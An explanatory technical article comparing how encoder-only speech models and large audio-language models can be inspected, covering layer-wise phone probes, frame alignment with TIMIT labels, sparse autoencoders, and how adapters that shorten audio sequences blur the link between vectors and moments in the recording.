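# Why large audio-language models are harder to inspect than encoder-only speech models

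## What is a large audio-language model, and what does inspecting it involve?

A large audio-language model (LALM) is a language model that accepts sound as well as text and replies mainly in text. A user can give it a recording and ask for a transcript, a translation, or an answer to a question about what the speaker said. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) calls such systems "speech-aware text" models. In its notation, an LALM models p(text | speech, text), the probability of a written answer given a recording and a written instruction.

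An older way to do the same job is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a text-only language model works on it. Arora and colleagues rate cascades as a strong baseline. But a transcript drops tone of voice, so the language model can miss sarcasm, and any recognition error carries over into its input. An LALM avoids both problems by feeding vectors (lists of numbers) made from the sound straight into the language model. This makes the input harder to inspect, because the language model receives a few hundred vectors instead of a transcript that anyone can read. Inspecting the model means working out what information about the sound those vectors hold, and which moment of the recording it belongs to.

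### One sentence in an encoder-only model

At the usual 16,000 samples a second, a two-second recording of someone saying "Tell me the time" is a list of 32,000 numbers. An encoder-only speech model turns this list into a sequence of vectors, and no part of the model generates text.

The standard example is wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained on raw audio without transcripts. Seven convolutional blocks shorten the waveform, each applying the same small computation at regular steps along its input. Their step sizes multiply to 320 samples, so they output one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound. Each of these time steps is called a frame, and the example sentence yields 99 frames.

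The 99 vectors then pass through a stack of Transformer layers, 12 in the smaller version of the model and 24 in the larger. Each layer takes in a sequence of vectors and outputs another of the same length. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. For this sentence, the smaller model therefore produces nearly 1,200 hidden states of 768 numbers each. The fortieth hidden state in each layer still corresponds to the fortieth frame, about 0.8 seconds into the audio.

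Positions exchange information through attention. For each position, the network computes a set of weights over the other positions, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, and adds the result to the position's own vector. In an encoder, the weights can fall on any part of the recording, earlier or later, so the fortieth state also includes information from the surrounding audio. The later models HuBERT and WavLM have the same general structure.

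Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has an encoder and a text-generating decoder. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two were trained together on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts. The encoder takes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time, and turns each 30-second window into 1,500 vectors, one every 20 milliseconds. The decoder then produces the transcript one word piece at a time. Whisper is therefore not an encoder-only model, but researchers often discard the decoder and use the encoder as one. LALM builders also keep only the encoder. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) notes that most audio-language models default to a speech-recognition encoder, typically Whisper's. The same network therefore appears on both sides of the comparison between speech encoders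 and LALMs.

### The same sentence in an LALM

A typical large audio-language model (LALM) consists of an encoder, an adapter and a language model. *Voxtral* (2025) describes two open-weight models from Mistral AI with this structure, which anyone can download.

Voxtral's encoder is based on Whisper's. It pads "Tell me the time" with silence to 30 seconds and produces 1,500 vectors, of which the first hundred cover the speech. These vectors then go to the adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. Voxtral's adapter also shortens the sequence by a factor of four, leaving 375 vectors, about 25 of them for the spoken sentence. It does this to reduce computation, since half an hour of audio would otherwise fill 90,000 places in the language model's input.

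*Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes two common kinds of adapter. One is a multi-layer perceptron, a few plain layers that resize the encoder's vectors. The other is a Q-Former, in which a fixed set of learned "query" vectors gathers information from the encoder's output by attention and returns a fixed number of new vectors. SALMONN, an early LALM, uses a Q-Former, but *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading models now largely use simple projections.

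Arora and colleagues write the rest of the chain compactly. Call the waveform $X$ and the written prompt $T$. The encoder and adapter turn $X$ into $L'$ vectors, and a lookup table turns the $N$ word pieces of $T$ into $N$ vectors of the same width. The language model takes both, joined end to end, as one sequence of $L' + N$ vectors and computes the next piece of text:

$$t' = \mathrm{Seq}\big(\mathrm{Adp}(\mathrm{Enc}(X)),\ \mathrm{Emb}(T)\big)$$

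It then appends $t'$ to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Audio positions are the places in the sequence that hold vectors made from sound, and text positions are those that hold pieces of the prompt or the answer. Each position has a hidden state at every layer. In Qwen-Audio, an LALM, the language model has 32 layers and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers (*Qwen-Audio*, 2023).

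Each position in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the order of the input matters. An answer position can draw on all the audio, but an audio position can draw on the prompt only if the prompt comes first. After the last layer, an output layer converts the newest state into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to generate text. Systems that also generate speech tend to keep this stage. For example, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a "Thinker" that generates text and a separate "Talker" that generates speech from the Thinker's text and internal representations.

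The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the encoder as supplying a stable summary of the sound and the language model as doing nearly everything else. This division complicates inspection because, if a researcher finds speech sounds represented in the language model's layers, the encoder may have already fully separated them.

### Models without an encoder

Some recent designs avoid this ambiguity by having no encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 that splits the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 samples each and uses a linear projection to feed each piece directly into the language model. A two-second recording of "Tell me the time" becomes 50 vectors. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own 640 samples, so any use of context has to happen inside the language model. Two smaller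 Gemma 4 models keep a conventional audio encoder.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, describe Mel-LLM, a similar system they built at Microsoft that takes in pieces of a spectrogram without an encoder. They dropped the encoder partly because the language model can use only what an encoder preserves. On Microsoft's in-house test sets, Mel-LLM made 11.3% more word errors than a version that started from a pretrained encoder. Ten times more training data cut the gap to 3.8%.

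### Speech sounds and their labels

A phone is a speech sound as someone actually pronounces it. A phoneme is a sound category that distinguishes words in a particular language. *Phone Realization in Speech Models* (Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the word "tell". Its phonemes are /tɛl/ for every English speaker, but its phones are [tʰɛɫ] in mainstream American English and [tʰɛl] in Scottish English. The superscript h marks a puff of air after the t, and ɫ is a "dark" l, made with the back of the tongue raised. Swapping one l for the other changes the accent but not the word.

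Ordinary spelling hides such differences, but some people need to see them. A clinician treating a child with a speech disorder wants to know which sounds the child produced, rather than which word the child meant to say. Language teachers need the same detail to correct pronunciation, and linguists need it to compare dialects. A readout of the sounds would also help to show whether an error in an LALM's answer about a recording began with the audio or later, in the reasoning.

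To study how a network represents phones, a researcher has to know which phone was sounding at each moment. Human annotators have marked this for a few corpora. Of these, most speech researchers use TIMIT, which contains five hours of read English with detailed labels. For other corpora, they rely on forced alignment, in which software uses a recording and its transcript to find where each word or phone starts and ends. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues aligned English and French speech with a program called the Montreal Forced Aligner.

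Forced alignment finds *when* the expected sounds occur, and those sounds usually come from a pronouncing dictionary. Unless the dictionary lists both kinds of l, the American and the Scottish "tell" get identical labels. An aligner's labels are therefore often closer to phonemes than to phones.

### How a probe works

When labels are available, the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on frozen hidden states to test whether some property can be read from them. The method came to speech from research on text models, where it flourished between 2016 and 2019 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general form. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and $f_l(x)$ is its hidden state at layer $l$. The probe is a second function $g$, trained while $f$ stays fixed, that maps $f_l(x)$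 to a guess about a property $z$, such as the current phone.

In a linear probe, $g$ consists of a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$. For a hidden state $h$, $Wh + b$ gives one score per candidate phone, and the probe predicts the phone with the highest score. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemma 4 12B in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*.

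They ran the TIMIT recordings through the model and stored the hidden state at every audio position and layer. They gave it no written prompt, because a prompt placed before the audio could influence the states they wanted to measure. They labeled each 40-millisecond piece of audio with the phone that overlapped it most and trained a separate probe for each layer. Each probe's $W$ has about 219,000 weights, because there are 57 phones and each hidden state has 3,840 numbers. They split the speakers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group, so no probe was tested on a speaker it had been trained on.

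The simplest score is accuracy, the share of pieces the probe labels correctly. A probe that does well on common sounds can have high accuracy even if it does badly on rare ones, so Rahul and colleagues relied mainly on macro-F1. For each phone, precision ($P$) is the share of the probe's guesses of that phone that are right, and recall ($R$) is the share of the phone's true occurrences that the probe finds. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all phones, with rare and common phones weighted equally. At the best layer, the phone probe scored 0.646 out of a possible 1. A predictor that always names the most frequent phone scored 0.003, because its F1 is low for that phone and zero for the other 56.

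They also trained a control probe on the same states after randomly permuting the labels, and it scored about 0.015. If it had scored close to the real probe, the result would have reflected the procedure more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a stricter check. They devised tasks with random labels that a probe can solve only by memorising, and defined selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. A large, flexible probe can do well on both, so a high score on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes tend to be more selective, which is the main argument for using them. The permuted labels in the Gemma experiment are a milder test because they give a probe nothing it can apply to new speakers, so they mainly establish the chance score.

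A low score can also mislead, because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Belinkov cites researchers who argue for using the most complex probe available when the aim is to estimate how much information a state holds.

The larger caution is that a high probe score shows only that information can be read from a model's state. Because the probe is trained separately from the model, it can learn to read information that the model does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained text models on data where every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states. Similarly, a probe might detect an American speaker's dark l at some layer of an LALM that would give the same answer without it.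 Rahul and colleagues therefore present their results as a map of what information is accessible and make no claim about what drives the model's output.

### The complaint about LALMs

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who introduced a phone-recognition benchmark called PRiSM, write that the internal states of large audio-language models (LALMs) are "often inaccessible or difficult to analyze" because the models focus mainly on text output and lack strict temporal alignment with the input speech. They state this as background and did not test it. They examined LALMs mostly by prompting them because they considered the states hard to access or pool.

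The complaint combines several separate issues. "Inaccessible" is a fair description of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two LALMs in the benchmark, because Google does not release its weights, but the other, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, has open weights. Text output does carry little information about how speech sounds. A Scottish and an American speaker who say "Tell me the time" should get the same reply, and a transcript would spell both requests the same way. But this does not hinder anyone who can read the model's hidden states directly.

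Missing alignment between a model's vectors and the audio is a more serious problem than limited access, because it would remain even with full access. A probe for phones needs a label for every vector, and researchers can't label a vector without knowing which stretch of sound it represents. The question is how much of this difficulty comes from the models and how much from researchers' tools and habits. Alignment is not missing in every LALM, since each audio position in Gemma 4 12B starts from a known 40 milliseconds of waveform. Most LALMs, though, put an encoder and an adapter between the waveform and the language model.

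## Why are encoder-only speech models easier to inspect?

In an encoder-only speech model, each hidden state in every layer corresponds to a 20-millisecond frame of the recording. If we know when the speaker produced each phone, we can use simple arithmetic to label each hidden state with its phone. Most of the evidence about how speech models represent phones depends on this labeling.

### Labelling the frames

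The labels often come from TIMIT, the corpus that Rahul and colleagues used to probe Gemma 4. It contains recordings of 630 speakers of American English reading ten sentences each. *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) describes its transcriptions as hand-verified. Each recording comes with a text file that lists the phones and the sample numbers where each one starts and ends. *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, a guide to the corpus by the US standards institute NIST, reproduces the file for a woman reading "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year."

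The word "dark" runs from sample 17,503 to sample 23,360, about 0.37 seconds. wav2vec 2.0 computes its $k$-th vector from 400 samples beginning at sample $320(k-1)$, so the middle of frame $k$ falls at sample $320k - 120$. A simple rule, which *S-JEPA* (2026) spells out for its own phone probes, gives each frame the label of the phone that contains its midpoint. Under that rule "dark" gets 18 frames:

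| TIMIT label | Sound | Samples | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| dcl | closure before the d | 17,503–18,540 | 56–58 |
| d | release of the d | 18,540–18,950 | 59 |
| aa | vowel | 18,950–21,053 | 60–66 |
| r | r | 21,053–22,200 | 67–69 |
| kcl | closure before the k | 22,200–22,740 | 70–71 |
| k | release of the k | 22,740–23,360 | 72–73 |

Labels are approximate near a boundary. The midpoint of frame 66 is sample 21,000, just inside the vowel, but more than a third of the frame's audio belongs to the r. Some researchers avoid such frames by using only the middle of each phone.

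### One probe per layer

Once the frames are labelled, a researcher trains one probe per layer, as in the Gemma experiment, and plots the scores from the first layer to the last. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) did this for the 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*. They merged TIMIT's 61 labels into 38 phoneme classes, trained the probes on 3,696 utterances and tested them on 1,344 from other speakers. They left out the two sentences that all 630 speakers read, including the one above, because these would have put the same words in both the training and test sets.

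In wav2vec 2.0, the macro-F1 of probes for phoneme identity peaks at 0.83 in layer 8 and drops to 0.69 in layer 12. In HuBERT, it starts at about 0.68 in the lowest layers, peaks at 0.76 in layer 9 and ends near 0.72. These probes had one small hidden layer, but linear probes on HuBERT also did best at layer 9, so the peak does not depend on a flexible probe.

Other properties vary differently across layers. Layer 1 gives the best estimate of the voice's absolute pitch. Phone boundaries are almost equally readable in every layer. A probe that had to place each boundary within one frame of the true one scored between 0.73 and 0.79 in all 12 layers of both models. So the timing of phones is still readable in the top layers, even where their identity gets harder to read.

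Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) showed the general shape of these curves in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, which compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with several kinds of label. The lowest layers resembled a spectrogram, the next ones corresponded to phones, and later ones to the identity of words and some of their meaning. The upper layers then became more like the input again. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) extended the work to 11 models in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* and found phone information concentrated higher up in HuBERT and WavLM. A network with random weights changed little from layer to layer, so the curves come from training.

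In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) then asked whether words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", have more similar vectors than words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". The words that sound alike had more similar vectors in every layer of every model they tested.

### Why the states stay near their own moment

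Attention could in principle move information about the first second of a recording to the last position. Training discourages this in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which all learn by masked prediction. The training program hides stretches of frames, and the model has to identify what was at each hidden position. wav2vec 2.0 must pick the true local feature out of a set of wrong ones, while HuBERT and WavLM must predict the number of the cluster to which the hidden frame belongs. For the cluster version, the quantity that training minimises is

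$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $z_t$ is the cluster number of frame $t$, and $h_t$ is the final hidden state at the same position. The target and the state share the index $t$. A network that moved its information about frame 60 to position 75 would do badly at both.

The choice of target also affects which layer best represents phones. HuBERT is trained in two rounds. The first uses clusters of simple acoustic features, and the second trains a new model on clusters taken from layer 6 of the first. When Tanibata and colleagues compared the two models after 250,000 updates each, the best layer for phonemes was layer 5 in the first and layer 9 in the second. The objective was the same, so the new targets must account for the difference. Huo and Dunbar (2025) had already reached the same view from their own comparison of layers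 in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. The peak at layer 9 therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and phones may peak at a different depth in another model.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a common objective for speech recognisers, also scores every frame. At each one the model outputs either a label or a blank, and a sequence of outputs $\pi$ counts as correct if removing repeats and blanks leaves the transcript $y$. Training raises the total probability of all the correct sequences:

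$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y}\ \prod_t p(\pi_t \mid h_t)$$

CTC requires the labels to appear in the same order as in the transcript. But the transcript contains no timestamps, so CTC constrains the labels' timing less tightly than their order, and streaming CTC models can emit words late.

Some of the alignment comes from the architecture. Since each Transformer layer only adds to the vector already at a position, local information can pass up through the layers while staying at the same position. Tanibata and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training. After only 100 updates, the best boundary probes scored 0.65 to 0.68, while the best phoneme probes scored 0.18. Probes could therefore already find many of the boundaries between sounds when the networks had barely begun to learn what the sounds were.

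### How much of its surroundings a frame holds

None of this keeps a state purely local. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured how much each state depends on frames other than its own. They defined the influence of input frame $x_\tau$ on hidden state $h_t$ as the size of a derivative:

$$s(t,\tau) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_\tau} \right\rVert_F$$

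Influence is a single number that measures how strongly the state $h_t$ responds to a slight change in $x_\tau$. In every plotted HuBERT layer, average influence was highest at the state's own frame and fell off sharply and evenly on both sides.

They also cut HuBERT's input down to a window around the frame and measured how much the frame's state changed. They concluded that HuBERT uses about two seconds of sound on either side of the frame, with most of the influence coming from much closer in. When the input stopped 400 milliseconds after the frame, the error rate of a phone probe on layer 9 rose only from 11.9% to 12.5%.

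Context also helps the probe. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the share of influence from other frames grows from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levels off. Layers where this share is larger generally give lower phone error, except for the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, worked out how one vector can hold several phones without mixing them up. They built on an earlier finding that phone vectors behave additively. For example, the vector for [b] minus [d] plus [t] lies near [p]. [b] and [d] differ mostly in where the mouth closes, so adding their difference to [t] moves the closure to the lips.

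To find where the model stores the voicing of the *previous* phone, they took the state at the middle of each phone and sorted the states by whether the phone before was voiced, meaning pronounced with the vocal folds vibrating. They then subtracted one average from the other:

$$v^{-1}_{\text{voicing}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{previous phone voiced}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{previous phone voiceless}]$$

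They did the same for the current phone, the next one, and those two places away. The voicing directions for different positions were close to perpendicular, so it is possible to tell from a state which phone is voiced. This held in every layer of the large versions of all three models, both on TIMIT and on recordings from 95 languages the models were not trained on.

On this account, the state at frame 63, in the middle of the vowel of "dark", encodes in separate directions that the previous sound was a voiced stop, the current one is a low vowel, and the next is an r. The vectors are shorter for phones farther from the current one. Single states passed the additive test for the phones immediately before and after, but almost never for phones two places away. WavLM gave the clearest results and wav2vec 2.0 much weaker ones.

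The arrangement also follows the phones rather than a fixed window of time. As WavLM's frames approach a voiced phone, the evidence for "the next phone is voiced" is strong. It then fades while the evidence for "the current phone is voiced" rises, and on average the two curves cross at the boundary that TIMIT's annotators marked. Choi and colleagues suggest that masked prediction encourages this, since the sounds on either side of a gap help a model fill it, but they leave testing this to later work.

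A linear probe trained to predict the current phone can pick out the directions that encode it and ignore the rest. Raw similarity between vectors is less reliable. Choi and colleagues (2024) compared word vectors cut from a pass over the whole utterance with vectors from words run through the model alone. The vectors from the whole utterance were all similar, whichever words they came from, probably because attention had mixed the same context into each of them.

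### Readable is not the same as prominent

A single frame can also carry information about the whole recording. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on single frames of wav2vec 2.0 and scored them by balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies. Phone accuracy rose from 39.9% at the input to the first layer to 70.3% in layer 9, then fell to 46.3% in layer 12. Speaker accuracy in layer 12 was 94.5%. A classifier given only 25 acoustic measurements of a 20-millisecond stretch identified the right speaker 6% of the time, so much of the speaker information in each frame's state probably comes from the rest of the recording.

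It is tempting to read 94.5 against 70.3 and conclude that the model devotes more of its states to the speaker than to phones. The scores don't support that, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction of prediction. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that starts from known properties of the frame (acoustic measurements, phone probabilities, the speaker's identity and others) and predicts the hidden state. They measured the share of the state's variance that it fails to explain:

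$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

Then they removed one group of properties, refitted the regression, and recorded how much UV rose. The rise measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

In the standard wav2vec 2.0, removing phones or acoustics raised UV more than removing the speaker, the opposite of the ranking that the probe scores seem to imply. This mismatch was clearest in a version fine-tuned to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still decode phones from its top layers well above chance, yet removing the phone features made almost no difference to the reconstruction, so phones made up a negligible part of the state.

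The ranking needs some care, since a group with more numbers can explain more variance for that reason alone. When Shen and colleagues cut their word features from 100 numbers to 25, the measured contribution of words fell to 57% of its original size. Comparing the same group across models is safer. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe can't establish what the model uses.

Both kinds of probe need a list of properties chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder can turn up properties that nobody listed. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $x$ from a few active features out of a large stock:

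$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets all but the strongest features to zero. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active at a time.

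They looked for phonemes only afterwards, labeling a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. In the last layer, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's. This test is generous because each frame has dozens of active features and only one has to match, so the figures aren't comparable to a probe's accuracy. But the results do show that many features switch on and off in time with particular sounds. In layer 11 of HuBERT, two features marked the beginning and the end of speech.

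The features don't correspond one-to-one with phones. Aparin and colleagues had to delete 1,152 features, 19% of the total, to erase the spoken letter "A" almost entirely from HuBERT or Whisper states. Recognition of the other vowels held up until they had deleted more than 27%, so the features for different sounds are only partly separate.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of them recur when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed. Their counts for HuBERT support this in layers 10 and 12, but in layer 1 only 419 of the 6,144 features had a counterpart. A feature from a low layer may therefore reflect one training run of the autoencoder as much as it reflects HuBERT.

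Researchers can change features and watch how the output changes, which a probe alone does not allow. For example, Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues cut the rate of these false detections from 37% to 11% by adjusting 100 features in the last encoder layer, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the adjustment raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

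### An encoder that reverses time

The vector at position 60 need not be mainly about frame 60, although everything so far assumes it is. *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2024) reports speech recognisers whose encoder output ran backwards in 12 of 13 training runs, with some segments also shuffled in two of those. The recognisers had a Conformer encoder, a relative of the Transformer that adds convolutions. Like Whisper, they also had a decoder that writes the transcript, using attention to choose which encoder vectors to draw on. Training scored only the transcript, so information could end up at any position where the decoder could find it.

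Schmitt and colleagues found that early in training the decoder attends only to the first few encoder vectors, whichever word piece it is producing. They think it does so because the silence and padding at the edge of the recording make these vectors easy to pick out. The encoder then learns to gather information from the whole sentence into those vectors.

Next, the decoder starts to use a second position, which happens to be near the end of the sequence. The first word piece is the most useful thing to have there, so the encoder copies the start of the sentence to that position. The decoder can most easily find the next word piece right beside the previous one, so the sentence fills in from back to front.

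The reversal happens in block 10 of the encoder's 12 blocks. In a standard Transformer, the vector already at each position would carry the original order to later blocks, but a Conformer block ends with a normalisation step that interrupts this direct path. In block 10, the output of self-attention had an average size of 60, compared with 23 for the vector passed along from below, and after normalisation little except the reversed order remained.

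A frame-by-frame probe on such an encoder would learn from mismatched labels. If the encoder exactly reversed the TIMIT sentence, the vowel of "dark" would end up where the "sh" of "wash" belongs and would be labeled "sh". The researcher would see low scores and might conclude that the encoder had discarded the phones.

A higher word error rate can be a sign that an encoder has reversed the order of its output. On the harder of two development sets, the best reversed model had a word error rate of 6.8%, against 5.8% for a comparable model that kept its order, and other reversed runs reached 21.6%. A more direct check is to compute how sensitive each output word piece is to each frame of the encoder's *input*, which works even if the encoder rearranges the frames internally. Schmitt and colleagues used these sensitivities to locate word boundaries, with an average error of 72 milliseconds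 in a reversed model and 56 in a normal one. The average error for a CTC model with the same word pieces was 83 milliseconds. The reversed model's timing could therefore be recovered from the sensitivities, but not from the order of the encoder's vectors.

The reversal is easy to prevent. Schmitt and colleagues never saw it when they added a CTC objective to the encoder. Many toolkits add one by default, which may be why nobody had reported the problem. Turning off self-attention for the first pass through the training data also worked.

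wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM are at little risk, because masked prediction ties each state to its own frame. Whisper is a closer call, since it too learned from transcripts through a decoder. But its encoder is a standard Transformer, in which Schmitt and colleagues would not expect a reversal to come easily. The sparse autoencoders give more direct evidence: features in the last encoder layer of Whisper-small match phonemes at the times given by forced alignment, and they could hardly do that if the sequence ran backwards.

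## Where does the link between internal states and moments in the audio weaken?

The lack of temporal alignment in large audio-language models (LALMs) covers three problems with different causes. One vector may span so much time that several phones share it. A vector may also hold information from moments other than its own. Finally, a text position, such as a word of the answer, does not correspond to any moment in the recording. Only some of these problems destroy information.

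### Fewer vectors per second

Whisper produces one vector every 20 milliseconds, but most LALMs give their language model fewer, partly to save computation and partly because the language model often does better with fewer. *Voxtral* compares 20, 40, 80 and 160 milliseconds per vector. Transcription accuracy barely fell at up to 80 milliseconds, but at 160 the word error rate on French rose by more than a percentage point. On spoken questions, the 80-millisecond version scored 1.5% higher than the 20-millisecond one. *Voxtral* suggests that 80 milliseconds of speech carry about as much information as one text token.

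*Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) reports a sharper effect. An LALM built on Whisper's encoder scored 66.3 on MMAU, a test of general audio understanding, with 80 milliseconds per vector, but only 46.1 with 40. With 160, it scored five points lower than with 80. Finer time resolution can help with pure transcription. In Fan and colleagues' encoder-free Mel-LLM, 10 and 20 milliseconds per vector gave lower word error rates than coarser settings but made the model much slower.

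The table shows how much time one vector covers when it enters the language model. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues give the figures for Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and SALMONN. The others come from the developers' own papers, including *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), *FireRedAudio* (2026), *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) and *SALMONN-2* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Time per vector | How the sequence gets shorter |
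|---|---|---|
| Whisper's encoder, for comparison | 20 ms | convolution |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40 ms | no encoder; waveform cut into pieces |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40 ms | halved after the encoder |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 80 ms | eightfold downsampling |
| Voxtral | 80 ms | adapter merges 4 vectors |
| FireRedAudio | 80 ms | adapter merges 4 vectors |
| Qwen3-Omni | 80 ms | convolution before the encoder's attention layers |
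| SALMONN-2 | 100 ms | adapter stacks 5 vectors |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 160 ms | convolution before the encoder's attention layers |
| MiMo-V2.6 | 160 ms | adapter merges 4 vectors of 40 ms |
| SALMONN | about 340 ms | Q-Former over windows of 17 vectors |

The interval has doubled with each generation of Qwen-Omni models, from 40 milliseconds in Qwen2.5-Omni to 160 in Qwen3.5-Omni, but it fell by more than two thirds between SALMONN and its successor.

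The detail kept within an interval depends on the method. Average pooling, which *Mellow* (2025) uses to shorten its sequence eightfold, is the crudest. The average of two vectors is the same in either order, so if each vector represented only its own sound, a t followed by an s would give the same result as an s followed by a t.

Stacking keeps the order. In SALMONN-2, Yang and colleagues join $q = 5$ neighbouring vectors end to end and pass the result through a small network $\phi$:

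$$G_m = [Z_{(m-1)q+1};\ \dots\ ;Z_{mq}], \qquad A_m = \phi(G_m)$$

The five vectors always fill $G_m$ in the same order, so stacking them loses no information. Any loss happens in $\phi$, which has to fit them into a single vector of the language model's width. Gemma 4 12B does much the same with raw samples, but it projects 640 of them into a vector of 3,840 numbers, which is more than large enough to hold them.

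Before MiMo-V2.6 merges anything, its audio tokenizer replaces each 40-millisecond vector with 20 entries from learned codebooks. The detail those entries fail to capture never reaches the language model.

Where a model shortens the audio sequence also affects what researchers can probe. In Voxtral and FireRedAudio, the adapter shortens it, so researchers can still probe the encoder's output, which has one state every 20 milliseconds. Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni shorten the spectrogram before their encoders' attention layers, so no part of the model has a finer sequence of contextual states.

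SALMONN's adapter, the Q-Former, replaces vectors instead of merging them. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *SALMONN*, first join the output of Whisper's encoder, frame by frame, to that of BEATs, an encoder for non-speech sounds. They cut the joint sequence into windows of 17 frames. In each window $Z_l$, a learned query $Q$, which starts out the same for every window and every recording, attends to the 17 frames and gathers a weighted mixture of their contents:

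$$H_l = \text{Q-Former}(Q, Z_l)$$

The language model receives only $H_l$, so 30 seconds of audio become 88 vectors. The weights could be large for a long vowel and close to zero for a short consonant beside it, because nothing guarantees each phone a share of the weight. The windows stay in order, however, and the $l$-th vector always covers the $l$-th third of a second. Tang and colleagues chose windows over a single Q-Former for the whole recording partly because speech recognition needs this temporal resolution.

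### Several phones under one label

A longer interval makes it harder to say which phone a vector represents. For example, an invented pronunciation of "tell" lasts 240 milliseconds, with 55 for the t, 80 for the vowel and 105 for the l. In this example, the word starts exactly where a vector's interval starts, and each vector's label is the phone that covers the largest part of its interval.

| Time per vector | Vectors | Labels | Vectors at least 80% one phone |
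|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 12 | t 3, ɛ 4, l 5 | 10 |
| 40 ms | 6 | t 1, ɛ 2, l 3 | 4 |
| 80 ms | 3 | t 1, ɛ 1, l 1 | 1 |
| 340 ms | 1, shared with the next 100 ms of speech | l 1 | 0 |

Rahul and colleagues measured this blur in Gemma 4 12B. They define a vector's purity as the share of its interval $I_i$ that its best-represented phone $p$ covers:

$$\text{purity}(i) = \max_p \frac{|I_i \cap p|}{|I_i|}$$

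In the invented word, the second 40-millisecond vector covers 15 milliseconds of t and 25 of the vowel, so it gets the vowel's label, with a purity of 62.5%. Of the 357,008 vectors that Rahul and colleagues extracted from TIMIT's training recordings, 70.9% had a purity of at least 80%, or 68.5% when silence was excluded.

Purity also depends on where a word falls relative to the interval boundaries. If "tell" started 20 milliseconds into an 80-millisecond interval, the vowel and the l would each account for more than 90% of a vector, giving two clean vectors instead of one. Researchers can't control this timing in natural recordings.

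Short sounds can disappear from the labels. In the TIMIT recording of "dark", the release of the d lasts 26 milliseconds. On Gemma's 40-millisecond grid, the release fills 61% of one interval, so that interval's vector is labeled "d". On an 80-millisecond grid starting at the same sample, the silence before the release covers 48% of the interval and the release covers 32%, so no vector is labeled "d".

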